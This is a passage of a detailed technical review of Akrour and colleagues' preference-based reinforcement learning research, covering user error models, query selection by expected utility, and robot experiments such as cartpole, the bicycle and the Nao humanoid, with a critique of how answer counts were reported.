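After 60 answers, only 75% of the 41 runs had learned the target behavior. Akrour and colleagues attribute this to the sampling, because MAY kept its original set of samples and a few of them soon held most of the importance weight. The samples covered the 25 dimensions thinly, which supports this explanation.

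The simulated user's rule caused another problem. During the first 15 demonstrations, the robot stayed mostly near its starting square. During the next 15, it explored more widely and concentrated on the corner with the goal. After that, it spread out over the grid again. The experiment measured how much time the robot spent at the goal, but the simulated user compared runs only by when the robot arrived, so its answers did not favor staying over leaving. Akrour and colleagues concluded that a user has to distinguish good runs from very good ones, as well as bad runs from very bad ones.

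### How much error should the robot expect?

The IBPS paper uses the same kind of grid to study user errors. The robot started in the center, and the goal was the upper right corner. This time the simulated user had a true utility for every square: 1 for the goal, 1/2 for the squares next to it, 1/4 for those two steps away, and so on. The vector of utilities was then scaled to length 1. The program could also renew its samples.

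Akrour and colleagues varied M_E, the limit that the simulated user's errors actually followed, and M_A, the limit that the robot assumed. Each could be 1, 1/2 or 1/4, and a higher M_E means a less reliable user. They averaged the results over 21 runs with up to 60 answers each.

The user's true reliability affected how fast the robot learned more than the robot's estimate of it did. A robot that greatly underestimated a reliable user (M_E = 1/4, M_A = 1) still learned faster than one that correctly judged a less reliable user (M_E = 1/2). *Programming by Feedback* reports the study again and says that the robot reached the target behavior after 30 answers. It attributes this slow learning to the behavior description, which does not record which squares are next to each other.

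More surprisingly, when M_E = 1/4, the simulated user made more mistakes if the robot assumed M_A = 1 than if it assumed the correct value. The same rule generated the mistakes in both cases, so the difference must have come from the questions the robot asked. A robot that expects many errors learns less from each answer, so it keeps showing poor runs, which are hard to tell apart.

An example makes this plausible. Suppose the user prefers one demonstration to another, and one set of weights scores the preferred demonstration 0.05 higher while a second set scores it 0.05 lower. With M_A = 1/4, this answer multiplies the odds of the first set against the second by 3.2. With M_A = 1, it multiplies them by only 1.5, so the robot needs nearly three such answers to learn as much.

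Early questions are also the hardest. If the program normalizes runs as in the docking trial, a run that stays at the start and one that stays one square closer to the goal differ in utility by only 0.047. A user with M_E = 1/4 ranks these two correctly 75% of the time. Once the robot can spend half its time at the goal, the difference from a run that stays at the start is 0.35, and the same user always ranks the two correctly. A user with M_E = 1 gets the first comparison right 60% of the time and the second 86% of the time.

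Akrour and colleagues call this a "cumulative (dis)advantage". A robot that trusts a reliable user learns faster and shows better runs, which makes the user even more reliable, while distrust has the opposite effect. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't report how far apart the runs in each question were, which would have tested it directly. The published error rates also don't fully support the 2014 paper's claim that distrust increases mistakes whatever the user's true reliability, since they compare two values of M_A only for the most reliable user.

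The simulated users made mistakes exactly as described by the robot's model of the user, so the study can't show whether people behave this way. Akrour pointed out in 2024 that most research in the field still relies on simulated users and that little is known about how well they match real ones. Some evidence from people suggests that the choice of questions matters. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), participants answered 15 questions from each of two selection methods, without knowing which method had produced which question. On two tasks, a simulated car and a robot that tosses an object, they found one method's questions significantly easier. This result is based on how easy the questions felt to participants, so it doesn't establish that they made fewer mistakes.

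### The cost of too much trust

Akrour and colleagues wrote on a 2014 poster that all users, including themselves, had made mistakes, so the computer should trust a user only to a limited extent, but that distrust leads to more mistakes. Sebag similarly ended her talk by recommending a bit of care, but not too much.

In the grid study, Akrour and colleagues tested the six combinations in which M_A was equal to or higher than M_E, but not the three in which the robot would have trusted its user too much. The most trusting robot tested with each type of user was therefore the one with the correct assumption. The results support the warning against distrust, because the correct assumption worked better than an overly pessimistic one, but they can't show whether too much trust would have helped or hurt.

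The formula suggests that underestimating how often a user errs could do serious harm. Suppose a user has M_E = 1 but the robot's assumed value, M_A, is 1/4. When two runs differ by 0.3, this user picks the worse one 17% of the time. The robot's model gives such a mistake zero probability because 0.3 is greater than M_A, so a single one reduces the probability of the user's true weights to zero. The program multiplies probabilities, so later correct answers cannot raise it again. If every sample contradicts at least one answer by more than M_A, every sample's probability drops to zero and the program has no estimate left.

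In less extreme cases the damage is smaller, because the program may keep weights close to the true ones, and these may still lead to a good policy. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, under mild assumptions about people's behavior, the error in what a program learns grows at most in proportion to the error in its model of the person. But treating a fairly common mistake as impossible is more than a small error in the model, so the error in what the program learns may also be large.

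In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) used the logistic model, in which a coefficient β measures the user's reliability, and found that overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. They proved that if the user never errs, the true reward remains among the best explanations of the answers, however low the assumed β, but that if the user does make a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. For example, a mistake on two runs that differ by 0.3 has a probability of 4.7% with β = 10 and 0.25% with β = 20. Because this probability never reaches zero, later answers can still correct the damage. In the Paris model, they can't once a mistake exceeds M. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) finds a similar asymmetry for robots that learn from human examples. In the worst case,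 a robot that overestimates a person's abilities learns the wrong goal, while one that underestimates them learns nothing.

Ghosal and colleagues found that underestimating the user's reliability can also do harm when the program chooses its own questions. In one test, comparisons were very reliable (β = 10) and human examples very unreliable (β = 0.1), but the program assumed β = 1 for both. Using the correct values to choose questions made a particularly large difference in this test. This agrees with the Paris finding that a wrong estimate of the user's reliability leads to worse questions, although here the program also chose which kind of feedback to ask for.

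Trusting the user too much is therefore worse than trusting them too little, because it can make the right behavior impossible to learn. Too little trust wastes the user's time, which matters when they give only a few dozen answers in total, but the robot can still learn the right behavior. If the user's reliability is unknown, it is better to set M slightly too high than slightly too low.

The alternative is to measure how error-prone the user is, which Ghosal and colleagues did by giving people a known goal and checking their answers against it. In a study with seven people, the measurement made little difference for comparisons because they were so easy, but it helped with the harder task of giving examples. In their simulations, the measurement took 20 answers (five for each of four known goals), four times as many as the docking robot needed to learn its task.

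## 2014: Programming by Feedback

In the docking trial, the program could calculate a good policy for any fixed set of weights w. That calculation can't maximize EUS directly, because EUS is an average over every w that might be the user's. In *Programming by Feedback* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2014), Akrour and colleagues get around this by solving a series of problems with fixed weights. They also make the broader claim that comparing a program's outputs can be a way of programming.

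### From specifications to comparisons

On their poster for the paper, Akrour and colleagues present the claim as a short history. In the 1970s, people told computers what to do through formal specifications. By the 1990s, they could give a program examples to learn from, such as labelled pictures. In the 2010s, a computer could propose solutions while the user only said which was better.

The nearest earlier idea was Holger Hoos's "programming by optimization" (2012), in which programmers leave design choices open and a computer tests which ones work best. This method requires a measure of success that a computer can calculate. In programming by feedback, the user's answers replace that measure.

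Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer (2015), in *Learning with the human in the loop*, use document search to explain why judging is easier than specifying. They compare writing a search query to translating into a foreign language, which takes vocabulary and grammar, and deciding whether a document is relevant to translating into one's own language, where context fills many of the gaps. Their oldest example of the approach is from 1996, when researchers used people's taste to guide a search for a coffee recipe.

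The 2014 paper orders methods by how much they ask of the user and how much they leave to the machine:

| Method | What the user does | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Gives every state a reward | Computes the best policy for those rewards |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrates a good behavior | Imitates it, with some variation |
| Co-active learning | Corrects the robot's attempt | Learns a utility and produces the best behavior under it |
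| Programming by feedback | Compares two attempts | Also chooses attempts for what the answer will reveal, and allows for mistakes |

In co-active learning, which Jain, Joachims and Saxena applied to robots in 2013, the user's corrections can lead the robot to behavior its own search would never have found. This is an advantage over the approach in the last row, where the robot receives only "better" or "worse" as feedback, so it has to find new behavior by itself and can get stuck.

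The ordering is also based only on what the user has to know. It leaves out what the engineer has to know to choose the features that describe a behavior, and the experimental results depended heavily on those features.

Programming by feedback is still a proposal as a general way to program, because every experiment in the paper trains a control policy. Unlike a specification, which applies to every input, a comparison covers only the runs the user has seen. An answer of "worse" also doesn't identify the fault. Sebag and colleagues describe the appeal of the approach as "No need to debug if you can just say: No !", but a programmer who debugs finds out which part is wrong. The group had known since 2011 that an opinion of a long run may rest on one short part of it. In 2014, Akrour and colleagues suggested that a later robot might ask the user directly whether the problem was its dancing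 or its running.

### Searching for a policy with a high EUS

The program keeps a probability distribution over w, as in 2013, and looks for a policy to compare with the incumbent u\*. If ū is the average behavior of the policy over many runs, the quantity to maximize is

EUS({ū, u\*}) = E[max(w·ū, w·u\*)].

The difficulty is the max. If the program knew in advance under which w the new behavior would win, it could average those vectors into one and look for the policy with the highest score under that average. But which w those are depends on the policy it is looking for. The program therefore alternates between the two:

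1. It draws a single w at random from the distribution and finds the policy with the highest score under it.
2. It takes all the w under which this policy's average behavior beats the incumbent, and averages them according to their probability.
3. It finds the policy with the highest score under that average.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the EUS stops rising.
5. It starts again from other random draws, and the robot demonstrates the policy with the highest EUS of all.

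Akrour and colleagues used ten starts, each of which reached a stopping point in fewer than ten rounds. A single question could therefore require close to 100 policy optimizations, none of which involve the user.

For example, suppose four features describe a behavior and the user cares about exactly one of them, each with a probability of 1/4. The incumbent scores 0.5 on every feature, and the robot can produce four other behaviors:

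| Behavior | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | EUS with the incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.650 |
| Q | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.725 |
| R | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.775 |
| S | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.625 |

If the program first draws the user who cares about feature 1, it finds P. P beats the incumbent on features 1 and 2, and the best behavior for those two together is Q. Q also beats the incumbent on feature 3, and the best behavior for features 1 to 3 is R. R beats the incumbent on the same three features, so the search stops.

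The program needs several starts because the result can depend on which user it draws first. If it had first drawn the user who cares about feature 4, it would have found S. S beats the incumbent only on feature 4, and nothing beats S on that feature, so the search would have stopped at once with an EUS of 0.625.

### Why the EUS never falls

The proof compares two successive behaviors, uᵢ and uᵢ₊₁. Let W⁺ be the set of w under which uᵢ beats the incumbent, and let w̄ be the average of W⁺.

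1. The EUS of uᵢ has two parts. Users in W⁺ pick uᵢ, which contributes P(W⁺) × (w̄·uᵢ). All other users keep the incumbent.
2. Now hand uᵢ₊₁ to the users in W⁺ and leave the incumbent with everyone else, whatever they would have preferred. The incumbent's part stays the same. The other part can't fall, because the program chose uᵢ₊₁ as the best behavior under w̄.
3. Finally, let every user choose freely between uᵢ₊₁ and the incumbent. Each one takes the better of the two, so the average can't fall here either. The result is the EUS of uᵢ₊₁.

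In the step from P to Q, the EUS starts at 0.65. Assigning Q to the users who care about features 1 and 2 raises it to 0.70. Letting everyone choose raises it further, to 0.725, because the user who cares about feature 3 also prefers Q.

The argument repeats the replacement step from Viappiani and Boutilier's equivalence proof, but changes only one of the two items because the incumbent stays. Viappiani later examined Akrour's doctoral thesis. According to LRI's record of the thesis, *Robust Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2014), Akrour defended it on 30 September 2014, and Sebag and Schoenauer supervised it. The work aimed to let uninitiated users teach robots new tasks, according to *Riad Akrour*, a page from the TU Darmstadt group he joined next.

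The proof assumes the imagined answer is free of error, as the 2013 algorithm did when choosing its questions, so W⁺ has a sharp boundary. Step 2 also assumes that uᵢ₊₁ is the best behavior under w̄, but it only needs uᵢ₊₁ to be at least as good as uᵢ. The guarantee therefore holds for an imperfect optimizer, as long as it keeps the old policy when it finds nothing better.

The proof doesn't cover the loss from holding the incumbent fixed. Akrour and colleagues say this loss is limited because EUS is submodular. However, the 75% guarantee for greedy pairs requires the first item to have the highest expected utility available, and an early incumbent may fall far short of that.

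### Scoring the average run

APRIL scored several runs of a policy and averaged the scores, whereas the 2014 algorithm averages the behaviors first and scores the average once.

The new score is never higher than the old one. For a fixed incumbent, EUS is an average of functions that are each the maximum of two linear functions, so it is convex. By Jensen's inequality, the value of a convex function at an average is at most the average of its values. The score of the average run is therefore a lower bound on the quantity the program is meant to maximize. Akrour noted in 2024 that a program choosing among policies, rather than runs, can maximize only such a bound.

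The gap can be large. Suppose the user cares about only one of two features, each equally likely, and the incumbent's feature values are (0.6, 0.6). A policy turns left or right with equal chance, producing (1, 0) or (0, 1). Either run has an EUS of 0.8 when paired with the incumbent. The average run is (0.5, 0.5), which is worse than the incumbent whichever feature the user cares about, so the bound is only 0.6.

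The low score is arguably right in this case, because a user who picks a lucky run gets only the policy behind it, and that policy is worth 0.5. But the program may pass over a demonstration from which it would have learned a lot about the user. Akrour and colleagues planned to add the variability of a policy as a second criterion or as a constraint.

When the user stops, the program returns a policy generated from the final distribution over w instead of the incumbent's policy. This offers some protection against an incumbent that won by luck.

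### Plugging in an existing algorithm

Steps 1 and 3 of the search find the policy with the highest w·ū for a fixed w. If u records the time spent in each state, with later time steps counting for less, then w·ū is the ordinary return of reinforcement learning, with each state's weight as its reward. Any method that maximizes a return can therefore be used for these steps, and Akrour and colleagues used three such methods.

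"Programming by Feedback" used policy iteration for the grid. The program computes the return from each state under the current policy, switches every state to the action that looks best given those values, and repeats until nothing changes. With a finite number of states, this finds the best policy for the program's assumed transition probabilities.

Cartpole has continuous states, so they used least-squares policy iteration (LSPI), which Michail Lagoudakis and Ronald Parr published in 2003. LSPI represents the value of an action as a weighted sum of features and fits the weights to recorded transitions. A related technique estimates the discounted features of a policy from the same transitions.

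LSPI didn't produce a decent controller for the bicycle when the learned utility served as the reward, although the simulator was the same one Lagoudakis and Parr had used. Akrour and colleagues attribute this to LSPI keeping the average squared error small, while the quality of the resulting policy depends on the largest error. They switched to CMA-ES, which had done badly against APRIL when it needed a user's judgment for every trial. Here it tested policies in a simulator and scored them with the learned utility, so more trials did not mean more work for the user.

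The separation between scoring and searching is clearest in this experiment. Sebag and colleagues say that the space of behaviors must be simple enough to learn from few answers, while the space of policies must be expressive enough to contain a good policy. The bicycle policy was a neural network with 210 weights, but the user's answers had to determine only about 20 numbers.

### Cartpole: two answers

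In cartpole, a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. The state was the pole's angle and how fast it was changing, and the policy chose among three actions. Nine bell-shaped features, each centered on a different combination of angle and speed, described a run of up to 3,000 time steps. A simulated user preferred the longer run, with errors added according to the 2013 model. Akrour and colleagues measured the share of a run that the pole spent in equilibrium, averaged over 48 repetitions.

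Two answers were enough on average, regardless of the user's error limit M_E and the limit M_A that the program assumed. The feature closest to equilibrium received the highest weight.

Two answers of "better" or "worse" can distinguish at most four cases, which is too few to pick one feature out of nine, so many different weight vectors must lead to a policy that balances the pole. The published plot also starts at 0.65, which suggests that even the first policies balanced the pole for most of a run. The features and the recorded transitions had apparently brought the program close to a solution before the user gave any feedback.

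The same ease probably explains why errors made no difference. A user who errs only on close comparisons would rarely confuse a run in which the pole soon falls with one that lasts 3,000 steps. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method tolerates mistakes.

### The bicycle, and what "low noise" means

The bicycle task is harder. The four state variables are the lean of the bicycle, the angle of the handlebars and the rate at which each is changing. The policy sets the force on the handlebars and how far the rider leans, both of which are continuous. Controllers tended either to fall within 300 time steps or to stay up for the full 30,000, so the user probably had to compare two falls in most early questions. The program needed 15 answers on average over 21 repetitions.

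Akrour and colleagues give this figure for "the low noise setting (M_E = M_A = 1)" in both the published paper and the poster. Earlier in the paper, they explain that a higher M_E means a less competent user. The highest value they tested in the grid and cartpole studies was 1. A lower M also means a more consistent user in the 2015 slides, which repeat "low noise" for the bicycle.

The label may be wrong. If so, the result is better than it sounds, because 15 answers were enough even with the least reliable kind of user in the study.

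The label could also be right, because M is measured in units of utility, so its meaning depends on how large the utilities are. In the 2013 docking trial, no two runs could differ by more than √2, so M = 1 allowed errors on most comparisons. If a behavior is a discounted sum of features, with a discount factor of 0.95 as in the grid study, a feature that stays at 1 adds up to 20. Two runs could then easily differ by 5, and a user with M = 1 would always rank those two correctly. The paper doesn't give the scale of the bicycle's features, so we can't tell from the label how reliable the user was.

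Akrour and colleagues add that the results degrade gracefully as the noise increases. The plot they refer to has only one curve, for M_E = M_A = 1, so it does not support this claim.

### The comparison with Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli

Akrour and colleagues report that their method beat the best earlier results on both tasks. In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had needed about 15 answers on cartpole and about 20 on the bicycle. The tasks share their names, but the set-ups differ in most other respects:

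| | Akrour and colleagues | Wilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: answers | 2 | about 15 |
| Cartpole: state | 2 numbers | 4 numbers |
| Cartpole: new material per question | one run of up to 3,000 steps | two clips of 10 or 20 steps |
| Cartpole: numbers to learn from the answers | 9 | 12 |
| Bicycle: answers | 15 | about 20 |
| Bicycle: actions | continuous | 5 fixed choices |
| Bicycle: new material per question | one run of up to 30,000 steps | two clips of 300 steps |
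| Bicycle: numbers to learn from the answers | about 20 | 100 |

(The text of the 2012 paper gives the cartpole clips 10 steps, and a caption gives them 20.)

The cartpole task in "Programming by Feedback" required only a balanced pole, while Wilson and colleagues also required the cart to stay within bounds and near the middle of its track. A policy that balances the pole by rolling steadily to one side would therefore succeed only in the first task.

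The questions also took users different amounts of time to answer. Wilson and colleagues kept their clips short because they thought people could assess a snippet more easily than a whole solution. Their 15 cartpole questions require watching between 300 and 600 time steps. Two questions in the Paris format involve three runs, or up to 9,000 steps. On the bicycle, Wilson's 20 questions total 12,000 steps, less than half of one successful Paris demonstration. Since 300 steps are a few seconds of riding, a full demonstration lasts several minutes. A person might stop watching sooner, but the comparison is based only on the number of questions, not their length.

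Short clips also have a drawback. From most positions, a bicycle will fall whatever the policy does, so clips that start there all look alike. Wilson and colleagues therefore started their bicycle clips only from nearly balanced positions, which takes some knowledge of the task. Akrour and colleagues rightly count this as help that their own method didn't receive, though their method had other help from recorded transitions on cartpole and hand-made features.

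The simulated users also had different information. The Paris user on cartpole measured only how long the pole stayed up, while the user in the 2012 experiments knew a nearly optimal target policy and tended to prefer the clip closer to what that policy would have done.

Akrour and colleagues attribute their advantage on the bicycle to having fewer unknowns. Their program learned one weight for each of 20 features, while Wilson and colleagues' program learned the policy's own parameters, 20 for each of five actions, or 100 in all. This explanation is plausible for the bicycle, even though the task was harder for Akrour's program because its actions were continuous. But it doesn't explain cartpole, where the number of unknowns fell only from 12 to 9 while the number of answers fell from 15 to 2. The easier task and longer runs are more likely reasons for that difference.

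The counts also do not show that EUS chooses better questions. Wilson and colleagues found that random questions did almost as well as carefully chosen ones on the bicycle task, so improving on their 20 answers is weak evidence of better questions. Neither the 2012 nor the 2014 experiments test the Paris algorithm with a different rule for choosing demonstrations while keeping the same features and policy search.

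Wilson and colleagues did run that kind of test on their own method. Their simplest active rule draws two policies from the current estimate and uses them for a question if their clips differ enough. A more selective rule generates many candidate questions and picks the one whose answer should change the estimate most. In mountain car, 50 questions chosen by this second rule achieved what 500 random questions had not. Random questions there often paired nearly identical clips, and later questions tended to resemble earlier ones. Active choice also helped a lot on cartpole. It made little difference on the bicycle or on a swinging two-link robot, which random questions had already solved in about 25 answers.

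This is better evidence for active choice in robot learning than anything in the Paris series, although it supports rules other than EUS. Those rules select comparisons for what they would reveal about the target policy, whether or not the user would like either clip. It also suggests that the choice of questions matters when most pairs of policies behave so similarly that a randomly chosen comparison gives the program almost no information.

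### The Nao robot

The paper's last experiment used Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimeters tall, which had to reach a target posture such as a raised hand. It had three actions, always began in the same position, and took ten actions per demonstration. Akrour and colleagues averaged the results over five repetitions:

| | 13 states | 20 states |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the target | 5 actions | 10 actions |
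| Answers needed | 10 | 24 |

The 2015 slides give 12 and 25 answers instead, without explaining the change.

With 20 states, the shortest route was as long as a demonstration, so a successful run couldn't waste any actions and reached the target only at the end. Until the policy was almost perfect, the user saw only runs that stopped short. In the 13-state version, the robot could waste up to five actions and still arrive, or arrive early and stay. The rise from 10 answers to 24 may therefore be due as much to the length of the demonstrations as to the number of states.

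If a person gave these answers, they are much stronger evidence than another simulation would be. Akrour and colleagues call the experiment "on-board programming" and conclude that people can teach simple behaviors in minutes. The Nao plot also has no value for M_E, the setting that controls a simulated user's errors, although the plots for the other three tasks do. Both points suggest that a person answered. But the paper never states this, and neither do the poster or the slides, which use the phrase "training in-situ". That phrase describes where the robot learned, so it would fit equally well if a program had given the answers by comparing each run with a known target.

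The Nao trial therefore shows that the method can run on a humanoid robot, but it doesn't count as a test with human users. The 2013 docking trial, in which the authors themselves covered the robot's sensors, is still the clearest case in the series of people teaching a robot by comparing its demonstrations.

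## What the counts of comparisons leave out

The Nao robot reached its target posture after 10 or 24 answers from the user, but the program had already learned from 1,000 recorded movements. Between 2011 and 2014, Akrour and colleagues measured their progress mainly by how few answers the user had to give. The table lists those counts and what else each experiment needed.

| Experiment | Judgments needed | Who answered | Description of behavior | Source of movement data | Policy | Repetitions |
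|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 2011 | 39 demonstrations, each ranked against all earlier ones | program | up to 1,000 states found in the robot's log | simulator, about 2,700 robot runs | 121 weights | 41 |
| Mountain car, 2012 | 15 comparisons with the incumbent | program | states found in the log | simulator, number of runs not reported | 37 weights | 101 |
| Cancer treatment, 2012 | 15 comparisons | program | states found in the log | simulator, 11 runs per policy tried | 397 weights | 101 |
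| Docking, 2013 | 5 comparisons | the authors | 16 hand-made states | ready-made model | one of 5 actions per state | 5 |
| Grid, 2013 (MAY) | 60 comparisons, after which 75% of repetitions had succeeded | program | 25 squares | model of the grid | one of 5 actions per square | 41 |
| Grid, 2014 | 30 comparisons | program, with errors | 25 squares | 1,000 recorded transitions | one of 5 actions per square | 21 |
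| Cartpole, 2014 | 2 comparisons | program, with errors | 9 features | 33,000 recorded transitions | one of 3 actions | 48 |
| Bicycle, 2014 | 15 comparisons | program, with errors | about 20 features | simulator | 210 weights | 21 |
| Nao, 2014 | 10 or 24 comparisons | not stated | 13 or 20 states | 1,000 recorded transitions | one of 3 actions per state | 5 |

The drop from 39 judgments to 5 or 2 may not reflect steady improvement, because the task, the description of behavior and the movement data changed along with the algorithm. The judgments also differed, since one run could be anything from ten actions by the Nao to 30,000 time steps on the bicycle. The problem goes beyond the Paris group. Wirth and colleagues, including Akrour, observe in their 2017 survey that most publications in the field don't spell out the assumptions that matter for using an algorithm.

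### A ranking contains more than a comparison

In the maze, the user ranked each new run against all the earlier ones. Thirty-nine runs can be ordered in 39! ways, so a full ranking without ties carries up to log₂(39!) ≈ 154 bits. A choice between two runs carries at most one bit, so the 15 answers in the mountain-car task carried at most 15 bits, about a tenth of the maximum for the maze.

A user could build the ranking by binary insertion, which means comparing the new run with the one in the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Placing the k-th run takes at most log₂ k comparisons, rounded up. The second run takes one comparison, the third and fourth take two each, and the last seven take six each:

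1×1 + 2×2 + 4×3 + 8×4 + 16×5 + 7×6 = 171.

If the runs came in random order, the average would be about 156.

In the maze, Expert-Only, the search without a learned utility, needed 140 demonstrations. But an evolution strategy only requires identifying the best run, which takes 139 comparisons for 140 runs. PPL cut the number of runs the user had to watch from 140 to 39, but it may not have cut the number of comparisons. A real user would probably need fewer than 171 comparisons to rank PPL's 39 runs, because later runs tend to belong near the top of the list and a user who starts there can place them quickly.

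Much of the information in a ranking is also of little use. Knowing the order of the 20 worst runs helps little in learning how to reach the exit. If some w satisfies every pair, the 38 pairs of neighbors in the ranking already imply the other 703. In the 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues add that it is unclear whether people can reliably supply the extra information in a ranking.

In the APRIL paper, Akrour and colleagues describe PPL as comparing each new run only with the previous best, in which case 39 demonstrations would have carried at most 38 bits. But the 2011 paper says explicitly that the program used all t(t−1)/2 pairs, so the higher figure applies to the published experiment.

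An answer carries a full bit of information only if "better" and "worse" were equally likely beforehand. If a program showed runs of random quality, the t-th run would beat all the earlier ones with probability 1/t, and 15 answers would carry only 8.5 bits in total. Active choice can raise this total by making the answers less predictable, although a high EUS doesn't guarantee an unpredictable answer.

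APRIL needs fewer bits of information from the expert than inverse reinforcement learning, its competitor in 2012. If an expert drives the mountain car for 100 time steps with three possible actions at each, the record contains up to 158 bits. Many of those bits are redundant, but APRIL's 15 bits are still much less.

### Robot runs and recorded movements

Akrour and colleagues had the program make 70 practice runs before each new demonstration in the maze. That makes 2,590 runs for the 37 demonstrations after the first two, and the search for the first two added about 140. The user saw 39 of these roughly 2,700 runs. Every run, seen or unseen, lasted up to 2,000 time steps, so a real robot taking ten steps a second could have needed more than six days of driving.

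Expert-Only needed only its 140 demonstrations. By comparison, PPL spared the user 101 demonstrations but required about 2,590 extra robot runs, or about 26 for each demonstration saved.

The same calculation isn't possible for APRIL, because the paper doesn't report how many policies the program tried per question. In the cancer task, it scored each policy on 11 simulated patients. If it had tried 70 policies per question, as in the maze, 15 answers would have required 11,550 simulated treatments.

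In 2014, the group collected much of the movement data in advance. For cartpole, Akrour and colleagues used 33,000 transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. That is as many time steps as 11 full demonstrations, and the user answered twice. The Nao's 1,000 transitions equal 100 demonstrations of ten actions each. In the grid, 1,000 transitions average eight examples for each combination of square and action, enough for only a rough estimate of how often a move fails.

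The computation for a whole training session took less than a minute on an ordinary processor, except on the Nao, where it took ten minutes.

### When the trade is worth making

The group deliberately moved work from the person to the machine. Wirth and colleagues explain in the survey that whole runs are the easiest things for a user to judge, because the user can look at the outcome without knowing which action was right in which state. The program then has to work out which states or actions led to the user's preference, which takes more data and computation.

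Let h be the cost of one judgment to the user and c the cost of one unattended robot run. In the maze, PPL was cheaper than Expert-Only if

101·h > 2,590·c,

that is, if one judgment cost more than about 26 robot runs. In a fast simulator, this is almost always true. On a real robot, it depends on whether the robot can really practice unattended.

Somebody may have to carry the robot back to the start, as the user did after every docking demonstration. The survey reports no known algorithm that could handle comparisons between runs with different starting points, so this step could not be skipped. At ten steps a second, watching a maze run takes 200 seconds, and PPL saved the user about five and a half hours of watching. If a person had also needed eight seconds to reset the robot for every practice run, the resets would have taken up all the time saved.

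Recording transitions is a better use of effort because transitions describe how the robot moves and contain nothing about what the user wants. The group could have used the same 1,000 Nao transitions for a different posture or a different user. Each new task taught to the robot lowers the average recording effort per task, as long as the robot and its surroundings stay the same.

Using more practice runs to reduce the number of answers is a bad trade when the runs are dangerous or wear out the robot. Nobody could try thousands of bad drug schedules on real patients, so the cancer method would need a trustworthy simulator of the disease. Robot swarms are also difficult because they have no accurate simulator. But in 2013 and 2014, the program always had a simulator, a ready-made model of the robot's movements, or recorded data to build one from. Part of the reduction in answers therefore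 came from a resource that the original application lacked.

### Hand-made states and features

In the docking trial, Akrour and colleagues based the 16 states on where the target robot's lights appeared in the camera image. This built into the program the knowledge that only the lights in the image mattered.

On the grid, the program needed 30 answers when behavior was described by the time spent in each of 25 squares. A designer could have reduced this to one correct answer by describing behavior with a single number, the robot's average distance from the goal, because the user would only have to show that smaller is better. But a designer who can write down that number has practically written the reward function and no longer needs the user's comparisons.

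In most of the tasks with a hand-made description, the program needed between 0.2 and 1.2 answers per feature. Cartpole took 2 answers for 9 features, docking 5 for 16, the bicycle 15 for about 20, the larger Nao task 24 for 20, and the 2014 grid 30 for 25. MAY did worse on its 2013 grid, where a quarter of the repetitions had still not succeeded after 60 answers for 25 squares, or 2.4 per square. These tasks are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the counts are small in large part because the descriptions are short. The maze is an exception with a lower ratio, 39 demonstrations for up to 1,000 states, but it is also the hardest to compare with the others because the user supplied a full ranking.

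The comparison counts are well above the minimum needed to identify a goal. Five yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one item out of 20 or 25, if each question splits the remaining items in half. Comparing whole runs is a less direct way to identify a goal, because each run passes through several states and the robot may not yet be able to reach the state the user wants.

### What a simulated user can't show

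The docking trial is the only experiment in which people certainly gave the answers. Its five repetitions reached the goal after 25 answers in total, all given by the system's designers. The mountain-car result alone rests on more than 1,500 simulated answers.

Simulated users are useful because they can answer thousands of questions, and do so in the same way for every method. The experimenter also knows their true utility, so the group could count mistakes in the grid. With a person, an observer often can't tell a mistake from an unusual preference.

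A simulated user has the incumbent's exact score, whereas a person has to remember the run. The incumbent tends to get older as training goes on, because a good run is hard to beat, so a person depends on the oldest memories just when the differences between runs are smallest. In the 2013 error model, the chance of a mistake depends on the difference in utility but not on how long ago the user saw the incumbent.

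Simulated users don't get tired either, so they judge the same pair of runs as reliably on the 60th question as on the first. Akrour and colleagues expected real users to lose interest when the robot made little progress, then answer carelessly and get even worse demonstrations. The grid study found a similar vicious circle, but only because poor runs are hard to tell apart, and a real user's impatience would make it worse.

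People may also change their standards during training. A user may at first prefer any run in which the robot moves, and later care only whether it docks. The program fits a single w to all the answers, so it treats the early ones as evidence about the later standard. With M = 1 and two runs that differ in utility by 0.25, each answer multiplies the odds in favor of the standard it supports by about four. Ten answers under the old standard would take ten equally informative answers under the new one to cancel out, so a session of 15 answers would end before that happened.

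Finally, a formula can compare any two runs, but a person may be unable to choose between them if each is better in a different way. The simulated doctor in the cancer task added tumor size to toxicity, so a patient with a large tumor and no side effects counted the same as one with a small tumor and severe side effects. A real doctor might refuse to rank the two. According to the 2017 survey, a common simplification is to assume a strict preference between every two runs.

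Later work confirms that the choice of simulated user affects the results. In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2026) report that existing methods perform substantially worse when users make mistakes comparing similar runs, which tests with a perfect user would never reveal. This criticism applies to the 2011 and 2012 experiments, whose simulated users never made mistakes. In 2013 and 2014, the group did test users who made such mistakes, but the mistakes followed the same formula that the program assumed.

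### The case for a proof of principle

Akrour and colleagues called the 2012 experiments a proof of concept and the 2014 ones a proof of principle. To show that a few comparisons can be enough, they only had to find tasks where this is true. A simulated user is a sensible first test, because a method that fails with a perfectly reliable user has little chance with a real one. The APRIL paper concludes, with suitable caution, that very limited outside information "might be sufficient" for reinforcement learning.

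One could argue that most of the work left out of the counts has nothing to do with comparisons. Least-squares policy iteration needs features and recorded transitions even when a designer supplies the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning needs features and a way of computing policies, as well as an expert's demonstration. The user's comparisons replaced only the reward function or the expert's demonstration, and two or even 30 answers are little to ask in place of either.

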